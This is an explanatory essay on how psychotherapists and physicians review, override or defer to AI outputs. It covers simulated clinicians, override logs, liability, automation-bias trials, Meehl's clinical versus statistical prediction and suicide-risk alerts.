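| Typed reason | 20 seconds per override | 25 minutes | Her explanation |
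| Hard stop with a supervisor | 2 minutes per override | 2.5 hours for each of them | A second opinion |
| Edit history | None | None | Both versions of the text |

Hard stops are too burdensome for ordinary edits. Designers could also require an extra step to accept a suggestion. A clinician might have to open the source passage before accepting a psychiatric label but be able to delete one with a single click. This suits session notes, where a wrong label can follow a client for years. For a warning of danger, dismissing it should require the extra step.

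### SimClinician's simulated psychologists

SimClinician tests such choices without recruiting anyone. It combines a diagnostic dashboard with a program that plays the psychologist. The cases come from E-DAIC, a research collection of clinical interviews, of which Cenacchi and colleagues used 276. The dashboard shows the transcript, features of the voice, and an animated avatar that reproduces the person's expressions and gaze without revealing their identity. An AI model rates depression (*d*) from 0 to 4 and post-traumatic stress disorder, or PTSD (*p*), from 0 to 2. The software combines the ratings into a risk score from 0 to 100:

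*R* = 100 × (0.6 × *d*/4 + 0.4 × *p*/2)

A person rated 2 for depression and 1 for PTSD scores 50. The simulated psychologist can confirm the ratings, override them upward or downward, or defer. An upward override raises both ratings by one point where the scale allows, which takes this person's score to 85. A psychologist who doubted only the depression rating could not override it alone.

The researchers gave each simulated psychologist one of three attitudes. Those with the "safety" attitude leaned towards higher ratings, those with "parsimony" leaned towards lower ones, and those with "deferral" tended to seek more information. The researchers also varied which of two displays was used, whether explanations were shown, whether the time limit was short or long, and whether overrides needed an extra confirmation step. This made 48 combinations, each with 10,000 simulated cases.

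Adding the confirmation step raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points. The safety psychologists accepted about 94% of ratings, while the parsimony psychologists overrode about 61% downward. Upward overrides did not exceed 8.4% in any combination, and the confirmation step reduced them by two to three points among the safety and deferral psychologists.

The 22.9-point rise is weak evidence about real psychologists because the researchers partly built it in. In the published algorithm, if the program selects an override whose probability is below a set level, it confirms the AI's rating instead. This rule can only increase acceptance, by an amount that depends on the level the researchers set. The algorithm's decision step uses only the AI's ratings, the resulting risk score and the psychologist's preset attitude. It doesn't use the transcript or check whether the AI is right, so higher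 acceptance could mean more correct diagnoses or more mistakes.

The large number of simulations doesn't help much either. The 480,000 cases reuse each interview about 1,700 times on average, so the narrow margins of error reflect the number of runs rather than the variety of people. Cenacchi and colleagues also report that 95% of decisions took no more than about 139 milliseconds, and conclude that the extra step adds little time. But that figure measures how fast the program runs, and a psychologist could not read one sentence of the transcript in that time.

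The researchers welcome the fall in upward overrides because unnecessary escalation is expensive and can make patients anxious. But the simulation does not identify which escalations were unnecessary. They also found that their model consistently underestimated PTSD because the data contained few cases of it. A real psychologist would often be right to override those ratings upward, and the extra step could discourage her from doing so.

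Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated clinicians are simple and warn against mistaking simulated gains for clinical ones. They recommend adjusting SimClinician to match a small group of real clinicians before any wider use. The program is useful for finding faults in a dashboard and planning a study with real clinicians, but its results are not yet a reason to add a confirmation step to a clinic's software.

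### What an override log can show

A log can record when a clinician deleted an AI suggestion such as "possible psychosis", but not whether she was right, and it includes her reason only if she gave one. When a clinician accepts wrong advice without noticing the error, the log entry looks the same as one for correct advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Those rates could mean that most of the alerts were useless or that tired clinicians dismissed useful ones.

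Singh and colleagues argue that developers should learn from overrides instead of trying to minimise them. They distinguish five causes:

- the clinician knows something about the patient that the software does not;
- she has the same information but disagrees;
- she agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools;
- an institutional protocol requires something else;
- she lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

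An override caused by missing information suggests that the software needs better input, while one caused by lack of skill suggests that the clinician needs support. Their model therefore gives more weight to skilled clinicians. The probability that a clinician prefers her own action *a* to the recommendation *r* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)]))

where *R* is now the value of an action and β rises with the clinician's skill in that area. If her action is better by one unit, she prefers it 95% of the time when β is 3 but only 55% of the time when β is 0.2. An override from the less skilled clinician is little more informative than a coin toss. Acceptance can be equally uninformative, as with an invented clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them.

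The same problem could arise in psychotherapy. Suppose many therapists at a clinic have no training in exposure therapy, in which clients gradually face what they fear, so they keep rejecting it for clients with phobias. Software that learned from the raw count of rejections would stop suggesting it, even if it was the right treatment. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias".

Their remedy is untested. They work at a company, Altitude, and say they will report validation separately. Because clinicians don't label their overrides by cause, the software must infer it from patterns. The model also includes the payment contract in the value of an action, so it could learn what suits the organisation financially as well as what helps the patient. It was designed for chronic diseases such as heart failure, where repeated measurements show how patients fare, and psychotherapy offers fewer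 objective measurements.

It also requires a record of each clinician's overrides, which is sensitive information. The Senate bill would ban employers from sharing override data that identifies a clinician, although they could still review how well the AI performs. The ban has an exception for malpractice cases, so a patient's lawyer could still use the record against the clinician.

Edit histories raise a similar problem for clients. The bereaved woman's history would still contain "possible psychosis" after her clinician deleted it. Keeping the phrase there could help a developer discover that the software mislabels grief, but it could harm the woman if software later treated the deleted phrase as a finding. The clinic should keep rejected text out of the clinical record and out of the material that software uses to draft new notes.

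### Whether to require reasons

Asking for a reason would make the log far more informative, but it could discourage clinicians from overriding. In the nurses' survey, 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts, which suggests that people avoid extra work if they can. Cenacchi and colleagues cite evidence that prompts to justify an override reduced inappropriate prescribing. That is a good result if the software's flags are usually right, but the same prompts would also discourage clinicians from correcting its mistakes.

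Suppose that requiring clinicians to give a reason deters 20 of every 100 rejections. If 15 of those 20 would have removed real errors, the clinic's records keep 15 errors and avoid only five mistaken deletions. If the proportions were reversed, the requirement would be worth having. A clinic can find out which case is closer to its own only by checking a sample of rejected lines against the recordings.

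Defenders of required reasons are largely right that nobody can learn from an unexplained override, but a required reason may be false. Few therapists would select "I lack the skill" if a manager could see it. An uncorrected error also harms the current client, while better data mostly helps future clients. A sensible compromise is to let the override take effect immediately, then offer a short, optional menu of reasons, and ask clinicians about a small sample of both rejections and acceptances. A required reason is easier to justify when a clinician dismisses a warning of serious danger, since a mistake there could be fatal.

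### Who is responsible for a wrong decision

A clinician can reject correct advice or accept wrong advice, and either can harm a client. In a negligence case, courts usually ask whether she met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done with the information available at the time. That standard applies whether she followed the software's advice or rejected it, so neither choice alone determines whether she was negligent.

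In practice, a therapist may take a greater legal risk by rejecting AI advice than by following it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If the same is true of therapists, a cautious one might accept advice she doubts because agreement is easier to defend in court. A law against employer retaliation would not remove that pressure, which would also affect therapists in private practice.

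If a clinician accepts wrong advice, the developer may blame her. Alex Siegel, a lawyer and psychologist at ASPPB, says practitioners may ultimately be held responsible for how they use AI, even when another company supplies it. He adds that some jurisdictions place responsibility on mental health professionals and hold the platforms harmless. He advises practitioners to document carefully how they select and use a product.

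The developer might argue that the clinician's failure to override was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the developer's own fault and the harm. AB 2575 would have banned this defence in California, but the governor vetoed the bill, so developers can still try it. The Board of Behavioral Sciences notes that they already cannot defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

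AB 2575 would still have let a developer present evidence that the clinician was partly at fault. Dividing the blame seems fairer than placing it all on one party. Suppose software drafts a note that omits a client's remark about wanting to die, and the clinic gives the therapist no transcript and two minutes to sign the note. She may have been careless to sign, but the developer and the clinic both made her mistake more likely.

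### The client's right to refuse or contest

Cline says psychologists should tell clients at intake which AI tool they plan to use and how, and should not use it for that purpose if the client doesn't consent. A client's refusal, like a clinician's override, is real only if it carries no penalty. Colorado meets that condition, at least for recording, by requiring clinicians to treat clients who refuse to be recorded.

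King, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Fairness Considerations in AI-Based Deception Detection Technologies*, held focus groups about a hypothetical AI system that would detect deception during therapy. All 18 participants were both mental health clinicians and therapy clients. Fourteen raised the importance of letting clients disclose things at their own pace, and seven raised a client's right to lie. Eleven mentioned the imbalance of power between client and clinician, which can make it hard to say no.

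King and colleagues recommend ongoing consent instead of a single agreement. This makes sense for ordinary transcription too, because a client who signs a form at intake may not know he will want to discuss an affair or a crime in the sixth session. He should be able to stop the recording then without ending therapy. But the participants were reacting to a much more intrusive tool than a note-taker, and as clinicians they were probably better able to refuse than most clients.

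Clients can contest an AI output only if they know it exists, and this matters most when the clinician has accepted it. If the bereaved woman's clinician had approved "possible psychosis", the woman might have had to argue against a label that makes people less likely to believe her. When a client disputes a line, the clinician should check it against the recording or transcript and correct any error. If they still disagree about what the client's words mean, the clinician doesn't have to adopt the client's interpretation but should record both.

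## Whether clinicians catch AI errors and improve on AI advice

Clinicians who are free to override AI may still leave its errors in place or replace correct output with errors of their own. Researchers have found both, and a clinic that pushes its staff to make one mistake less often may see more of the other.

### Accepting errors and missing omissions

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. A clinician may accept something the software got wrong, such as by signing "possible psychosis" into the bereaved woman's record, or may fail to notice something the draft left out, such as her remark about being a burden.

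Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts a check. Cooper and colleagues point out that an omission is invisible to a psychologist who cannot name what is missing. Omissions may also be the more common problem in session notes, as they were in the Berlin test. Most experiments on automation bias give clinicians wrong advice, so they are better evidence about whether clinicians accept errors than about whether they notice omissions.

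### Physicians given wrong advice on purpose

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual resources. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

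Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

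These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because half of the flawed group's cases came with correct advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the whole gap came from the other three. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis would then have been right in about 62% of cases despite wrong advice, compared with about 90% when the advice was correct.

The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the published averages do not separate how much of the 14-point gap came from wrong advice lowering scores and how much came from correct advice raising them. For example, a wrong suggestion does not lower the score of a physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway, but a correct suggestion may have raised the score of a similar physician in the other group.

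### How far the result applies to therapists

The finding applies best where a therapist has no more information about a client than the software does, since the physicians and ChatGPT had the same written case. This happens when she reads a brief or checks a triage score for someone she has never met. When she reads a session summary, she has also heard the conversation, so she should notice an invented statement more easily than the physicians noticed a wrong diagnosis, at least if she reads the draft soon after the session.

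The trial probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in a clinic. Half of the flawed group's cases contained an error, so a careful reader had reason to become suspicious early. A therapist whose software is right 19 times in 20 has less reason to check each draft closely. The physicians also had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. At that pace, a therapist with 25 sessions a week would spend more than five hours reviewing drafts.

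ChatGPT-4o's age matters less here than in most AI research, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but clinicians would not necessarily spot the remaining ones more easily, and might find them harder to spot if the model also wrote more convincingly.

### Psychiatrists who ignored good advice

An older experiment tested people closer to psychotherapy and included the missing comparison with unaided decisions. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios: five with no recommendation, eight with a correct one and four with an incorrect one. The researchers simulated the recommendations instead of running a real model.

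Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or the best (1). One incorrect recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice, 0.299 with incorrect advice and 0.384 with correct advice. Compared with no advice, only the fall with incorrect advice was significant. Clinicians' confidence barely changed between the three conditions, so they could not have used it to tell when they had been misled.

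Bad advice did some harm, but ignoring good advice did far more. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own, while clinicians who saw its recommendations scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored unaided. The comparison favors the system, because the researchers fixed its accuracy in advance and defined "correct" as the experts' top choice. They also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn whether to trust any particular one. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a clinician with a good tool will do better than either alone.

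Explanations did not solve the problem, and a list of true facts about a patient can make a bad recommendation look well founded. The average score fell furthest, to 0.262, when the screen showed an incorrect recommendation with four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. This was the only type of explanation for which the drop from the unaided score was statistically significant.

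### Clinical and statistical prediction

The worry that clinicians make good predictions worse long predates language models. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts about a person in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula gives those facts the same weights every time. He reviewed the studies then available and found that the formula did at least as well as the professional in nearly all of them.

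Later reviews mostly supported his conclusion. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies from medicine and psychology and found a modest average advantage for formulas over clinicians' judgment. The two often tied, and clinicians did clearly better in only a few studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 56 years of research and also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

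A formula has two advantages over a therapist's judgment. It treats the same facts the same way every time, and its developers set its weights by checking them against outcomes. A therapist often never learns what happened to a client who dropped out, so she has little chance to correct how she weighs the facts.

This research supports a presumption in favour of AI outputs only when they come from formulas that predict a defined outcome, such as relapse, and have been tested on real cases. A dropout score can meet that description. The phrase "possible psychosis" in a draft summary does not, because the language model that wrote it was not fitted to the outcomes of similar clients. The research also does not show that a formula could have gathered the facts it used. In many of these studies, a clinician had supplied some of them.

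### The broken leg

Meehl allowed an exception, which he illustrated with a man who goes to the cinema on a regular night. A formula may predict with high confidence that he will go this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

The exception applies only when the fact is reasonably certain, is not already included in the formula, and has a strong bearing on the outcome. If software recommends a weekly therapy group for a client whose new job requires him to work on the evenings it meets, his therapist should override the recommendation. If she overrode it only because he seemed better suited to individual therapy, she would be relying on the kind of impression that formulas have usually matched or beaten.

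Clinicians can see too many cases as exceptions to an algorithm. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Psychotherapists are especially tempted to override this advice because they know details of each client's story that no formula includes, most of which will have little bearing on whether the client drops out.

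### The Trier Treatment Navigator

Therapists at the University of Trier's outpatient clinic in Germany use the Trier Treatment Navigator, which gives advice they are free to overrule. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. When a new patient arrives, the software finds the most similar past patients in the clinic's archive. It then compares how much they improved when their therapists concentrated on solving problems, on motivation or on a mixture of the two. The therapist sees the results as a graph and chooses a strategy for the first ten sessions.

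After the first four sessions, the software can also send the therapist progress alerts, with links to worksheets and videos on topics such as motivation and the therapeutic alliance.

The Trier team tested the system in a randomised trial with 538 patients. The same therapists treated patients with and without it, so differences between the two groups can't be explained by one having better therapists. Feedback had no overall effect on outcomes. But patients whose therapists followed the recommended strategy did about 0.3 standard deviations better than those whose therapists did not. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 62% of the first group did better than the average patient in the second.

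The trial does not establish that overriding the software harmed patients. The researchers randomly assigned access to the system, but therapists decided whether to follow it. A therapist may abandon the recommended strategy because a patient is already doing badly. Therapists who follow advice may also differ from those who don't. Lutz and colleagues found better outcomes where therapists had more positive attitudes to feedback and more confidence in using it.

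How much benefit a client loses when a therapist overrides a recommendation probably also depends on how strong the recommendation is. Lutz and colleagues describe a German model that chooses between cognitive behavioural and psychodynamic therapy. In a test on 413 patients whose data were not used to build the model, receiving the recommended therapy made almost no difference overall (0.09 standard deviations), but the difference was 0.33 among the half with the strongest recommendations. A British model that chose between cognitive behavioural therapy and person-centred therapy showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.21 overall and 0.38 for the strongest recommendations. A therapist who overrides a weak recommendation to suit a client's preference therefore gives up very little, and the software should show which recommendations are weak.

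### Later trials of treatment selection

In *A pilot cluster randomised controlled trial of psychological treatment selection for depression*, Gonzalez Salas Duhne, Delgadillo and colleagues (2026) plan to screen 376 patients at six to ten British sites of the National Health Service's talking therapies programme. Software called TherapyMatch-D will recommend either cognitive behavioural therapy or person-centred counselling, but only for the roughly 30% of patients likely to respond differently to the two. Therapist and patient will then decide together, and the researchers will record how often they follow the recommendation.

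In earlier data, patients in this 30% who happened to receive the better-matched therapy had more than twice the odds of recovering. The pilot will compare only about 60 such patients in each group, so it is unlikely to settle whether the tool helps, though it can show whether therapists will use it.

The protocol also describes a completed trial in which software recommended whether patients should start with brief or intensive treatment. Therapists mostly followed its recommendations, and the odds of improvement in depression were 1.4 times as high as under the usual system of starting most people with brief treatment. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the benefit of matching appeared among less complex patients given brief treatment, not among complex patients given intensive treatment.

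Fixed treatment rules have also done well in depression care. *Algorithm-guided treatment for major depressive disorder versus treatment as usual* reviewed seven randomised trials with 3,683 adults and found that patients treated by algorithm generally did better, with small to moderate effects. The algorithms led to more frequent changes of dose or treatment, so they may help partly by stopping doctors from leaving patients on an ineffective drug. Human involvement in care still seemed to matter, as half of the patients in one trial's computer-only decision support group dropped out.

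None of these trials randomly assigned therapists to override the software or comply with it. A direct test of Meehl's exception would let one group of therapists override freely and let another override only when they could name a specific fact the software lacked. If the second group's clients did better, unrestricted overrides would be doing harm.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

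Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Clinicians review them all and correct 60 of the errors, leaving 40. They also wrongly reject 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45 new errors. Review therefore reduces the total from 100 errors to 85. If clinicians wrongly reject 7% instead, they add 63 errors and the total is 103, which is worse than no review.

In general, let *q* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that clinicians correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject. The share wrong after review is

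*q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

Review reduces the number of errors only if *q* × *c* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *f*. With the figures above, review breaks even when clinicians wrongly reject 60/900, or about 6.7%, of the AI's correct advice. The table shows how this break-even rate changes with the AI's error rate if clinicians correct 60% of the errors.

| Outputs that are wrong | Highest wrongful rejection rate at which review still helps |
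|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 1.2% |

As AI software improves, clinicians have to be more selective about what they change, or their reviews will do more harm than good. For example, a habit of changing one line in twenty can start out useful when the tool is poor and become harmful once the tool is excellent.

The example assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that a correction is always right, that a wrongful rejection always puts an error in the record, and that all errors are equally harmful. Some of these assumptions favour review. If a third of the 60 corrections replaced one mistake with another, clinicians would fix only 40 errors, and the total number of errors at 5% would be 105.

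The assumption about harm usually makes review look less useful than it is. If leaving one of the software's errors in place is five times as bad as wrongly rejecting a correct output, then skipping review causes 500 units of harm. Review with the 7% rejection rate causes 40 × 5 + 63, or 263. A clinic could reasonably insist on reviewing psychiatric labels for this reason, even if review slightly increased the total number of errors.

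Experiments on medical diagnosis suggest that clinicians may not improve on AI advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians and found that those with access to a language model did not reason significantly better than those using only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians using conventional resources. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

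In these studies, clinicians and the AI tend to receive a case with the information already gathered, which removes much of what clinicians contribute. In practice, a physician decides what to ask, and a therapist also has to create the conditions in which a client will answer.

### Judging before reading the advice

Cooper and colleagues recommend that, "whenever feasible", psychologists reason independently before they consult AI. They argue that awareness of automation bias is not enough, since Qazi and colleagues' physicians had studied it and still made errors. In their view, the safeguard has to be built into how people work. A therapist who has noted her own impression can also compare it with the draft to see what the draft leaves out.

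Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and list where they agreed and disagreed. To test the effect of order directly, they showed some physicians the AI's opinion first and had others answer first. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it first averaged 85%.

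The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, which fits poorly with the advice to judge first.

This result does not refute the advice to judge first, because the AI averaged 87% on its own and so mostly influenced physicians for the better. Judging first should help most when the AI is wrong, and Everett and colleagues, unlike Qazi and colleagues, did not insert errors. A trial that inserted errors and tested both orders would show whether judging first protects against them. Until then, the advice makes most sense where software is often wrong or where the clinician has information it lacks. Both are true of session notes, but perhaps neither is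 true of a well-tested dropout score.

Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers influenced the AI. When physicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the system. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. The model had instructions to ignore the physician's answers but did not reliably follow them. A therapist who wants a second opinion should therefore write down her own view where the software cannot read it. Otherwise she may take the software's agreement as confirmation when it has partly repeated her own view.

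### Training and warnings

Training alone did not protect the physicians in the Pakistan trial, but it may still have helped. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial could not compare them with untrained physicians, who might have done worse.

Jacobs and colleagues' results suggest a risk in training that only makes people sceptical. Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident and less accurate. Familiarity was self-rated, so these results don't show what a good course would do. But a course that taught only how AI fails could raise the wrongful rejection rate, and the example of 1,000 outputs shows how little room there is for an increase. Therapists also need practice in recognising when the software is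 probably right and which facts count as a "broken leg" that justifies overriding it.

A warning attached to a particular output may work better than a general lesson. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, all with training in AI. They again received six cases with errors in three of the recommendations, which this time came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, together with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

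That result is encouraging, but it comes from a small preprint study. The trial presented both parts of the warning together, so it can't show which of them helped. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than the mistakes models commonly make. If three models misjudge grief in the same way, all of them could approve "possible psychosis". In psychotherapy, the method would also mean sending a client's words to more models, and perhaps to more companies.

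### Spot checks with known errors

To tell whether review helps, a clinic needs to estimate how many errors its clinicians catch. It could do this by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many the clinicians miss. Airports similarly test security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage.

A clinic needs many planted errors to estimate how often its clinicians catch them. If clinicians catch 30 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. One therapist who receives one planted error a week would need almost a year to reach 50. Ten therapists would reach 50 in five weeks. That is enough to evaluate the clinic's system, but not to judge any one therapist, since each would have received only five errors.

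Planted errors should include omissions, since a clinic that plants only false statements will train its staff to look only for those. The clinic also has to check a sample of rejected lines, since a therapist who rejects everything would pass a test based on planted errors alone.

Deliberately putting false information into a real client's draft note is dangerous, so the software would have to reveal and remove each planted error before the clinician could sign. Fictional clients would avoid this danger, but therapists would know they were being tested and would probably read more carefully than usual.

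### Limits on workload

Tired clinicians may skim a draft and accept its errors, or dismiss a correct suggestion because considering it takes effort. In the earlier example, suppose that overwork reduces the share of errors clinicians catch from 60% to 50% and raises wrongful rejections from 5% to 6%. The total number of mistakes rises from 85 to 104, so fairly small lapses in both directions can eliminate the benefit of review.

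The experiments roughly indicate how long careful review takes. Everett and colleagues' physicians spent between ten and a half and eleven and a half minutes on a case, and those who judged it before seeing the AI's advice took about a minute longer. Reviewing a session note is a different task, and much of the note needs only a glance. But a clinic that allows two minutes per draft cannot cite these trials as evidence that its reviews work. It would do better to limit how many drafts a clinician reviews in a day, or to have clinicians focus on diagnoses and statements about risk.

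A limit reduces the time AI saves. If drafting a note by hand takes ten minutes and reviewing an AI draft properly takes seven, the software saves three minutes per session, or 75 minutes over a week of 25 sessions. That is still worthwhile, but much less than a vendor would promise if it assumed that review takes one minute.

### Loss of skill

All these safeguards rely on clinicians who could do the task without AI. Medical Economics reports that doctors who used AI during colonoscopies have lost skill. Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from formulating a client's problems, so the size of any effect in psychotherapy is unknown. Therapists might also be slower than these doctors to notice a loss of skill, because a missed growth may turn up at the next examination, while a shallow formulation can go unchallenged for years.

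An experienced therapist who stops writing notes can probably recover the skill because she has years of practice behind her. A trainee who has always started from an AI draft may never learn to decide what matters in a session, which is much of what writing a note teaches. She would then be responsible for reviewing drafts without knowing what a good one contains.

Suppose that loss of skill reduces the share of AI errors that clinicians catch from 60% to 40%. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and clinicians wrongly reject 5% of the correct ones, the total of missed errors and wrongful rejections rises from 85 to 105. If the software also improves over the same period and makes only 50 errors, the total is about 78, lower than the original 85. A profession could therefore lose skill while its records became more accurate. Some people would accept that trade, as most of us accept that few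 people can still navigate by the stars.

The trade is worse in psychotherapy because the clinician also uses this skill during the session. A therapist decides what to ask next partly by interpreting the client's remarks as he speaks. If she instead waits to read an interpretation in a summary afterwards, she may not ask the question that would have made the summary accurate. She also needs the skill when the software fails or a client refuses to be recorded.

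Clinics can keep therapists in practice without taking much of their time. By the figures above, a therapist with 25 sessions a week could write five notes unaided in about 15 minutes more than it would take to review five AI drafts. Trainees could write their own notes and formulations for their first year and use AI only to criticise them. Staying in practice is also a second reason for therapists to reason before they consult the AI. Even if doing so never improved a decision, it would keep them practising the judgement they are responsible for.

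## Suicide risk and other crises

Crises are the hardest case for dividing work between software and clinicians because they are rare, missing one may be fatal, and someone has to act at once. A therapist can usually correct an error in a signed client record at the next session, but a mistake about suicide, violence at home or severe alcohol withdrawal may not leave that much time. The danger of missing a crisis is a reason to flag anyone who might be at risk. But few clients are, so most flags will be false alarms, and each one occupies a clinician whom another client may need urgently.

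### The arithmetic of a rare event

Suppose a service has 10,000 clients, of whom 50 will attempt suicide in the next year. Its software has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50 and misses ten. With a specificity of 90%, it also flags 995 of the other 9,950. Only 40 of the 1,035 flags (3.9%) are correct.

Such a flag still raises a client's estimated chance of an attempt from 0.5% to 3.9%, while the chance for an unflagged client falls to about 0.1%. A 3.9% chance is a good reason to ask a client about suicide, which takes a few minutes and does little harm, but a poor reason to force a hospital evaluation, because about 24 of every 25 flagged clients would not attempt suicide. Many of those 24 may be in distress, so talking with them is still worthwhile.

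If each assessment takes half an hour, the 1,035 flags require about 518 hours of work, or 13 hours for each true case. Assessment doesn't always prevent an attempt. If it prevented one in five, the service would avert eight attempts and carry out 129 assessments for each. Most clinicians would probably think that worthwhile, but the hours would have to be taken from other work, possibly the treatment of the same clients.

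If a stricter threshold lowered sensitivity to 40% and raised specificity to 99%, the software would flag about 120 clients, roughly 17% of them correctly, but it would miss 30 of the 50 instead of ten. Even with a much better tool, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about two in three flags would be false.

Asking clients directly about suicidal thoughts also misses many who are at risk. In *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, Department of Veterans Affairs researcher McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides among the department's patients occurred in people who had screened negative on the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. A flag can catch some of the people a direct question misses.

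### Pop-ups and passive notices

A suicide-risk flag helps only if a clinician acts on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of displaying such a flag in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Not all of the clinics screened every patient for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic data to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The estimate was 2% or more in 596 of 7,732 appointments.

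In about half of the 596 cases, chosen at random, a pop-up interrupted the clinician, who could dismiss it. In the others, a summary panel showed the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician saw the full alert only by moving the cursor over them.

Clinicians selected on screen that they would assess the patient in 121 of 289 appointments with a pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 with the passive notice (4%). The notes documented an assessment in only 63 of those 121 pop-up cases, compared with 11 of the 12 passive ones. Documented assessments followed 22% of all pop-ups and 4% of all passive notices. A year earlier, with no alert, the rate in the same clinics was 8%. The passive notice apparently did not increase screening, though the comparison with the previous year was not randomised.

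These results support using a pop-up for warnings of danger, provided that it is rare. At the trial's rate of 8% of appointments, a therapist with 25 sessions a week would see about two a week. Frequent pop-ups lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss warnings without considering them. A psychotherapist might gain less from a pop-up than a neurologist does, because psychotherapists already have more reason to ask about suicide. Only five of the trial's 71 clinicians were psychologists.

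Dismissing a pop-up can leave evidence that the software warned the clinician. Before the trial, Walsh and colleagues consulted the medical centre's legal office to avoid creating unintended liability for participants.

The trial cannot show whether either alert prevented harm, because it was too small to detect a change in suicide attempts. The medical centre recorded no attempts in either group within 30 days. The model had estimated the patients' average risk at a little over 3%, which would mean about 19 of the 561 patients attempting suicide. Either the model greatly overstated the risk in these clinics or some attempts never reached the medical centre's records. Assessment might have prevented a few, but clinicians chose to assess only a minority of the patients.

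### REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a suicide risk model nationally since 2017 through its REACH VET programme. Each month, software scans the health records of about six million patients and flags the 0.1% at each facility with the highest risk scores. The original model used 61 variables, including recent suicide attempts, prescriptions, emergency visits and diagnoses such as depression.

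A coordinator at the facility sees the names on a dashboard and contacts the right clinician for each veteran. The clinician re-evaluates the veteran's care, considers changes such as a safety plan or closer monitoring, and contacts the veteran. The software does not change treatment itself. Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the VA, says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that these conversations have no script. Staff tell veterans they have been identified as being at elevated risk, offer resources and ask what would help.

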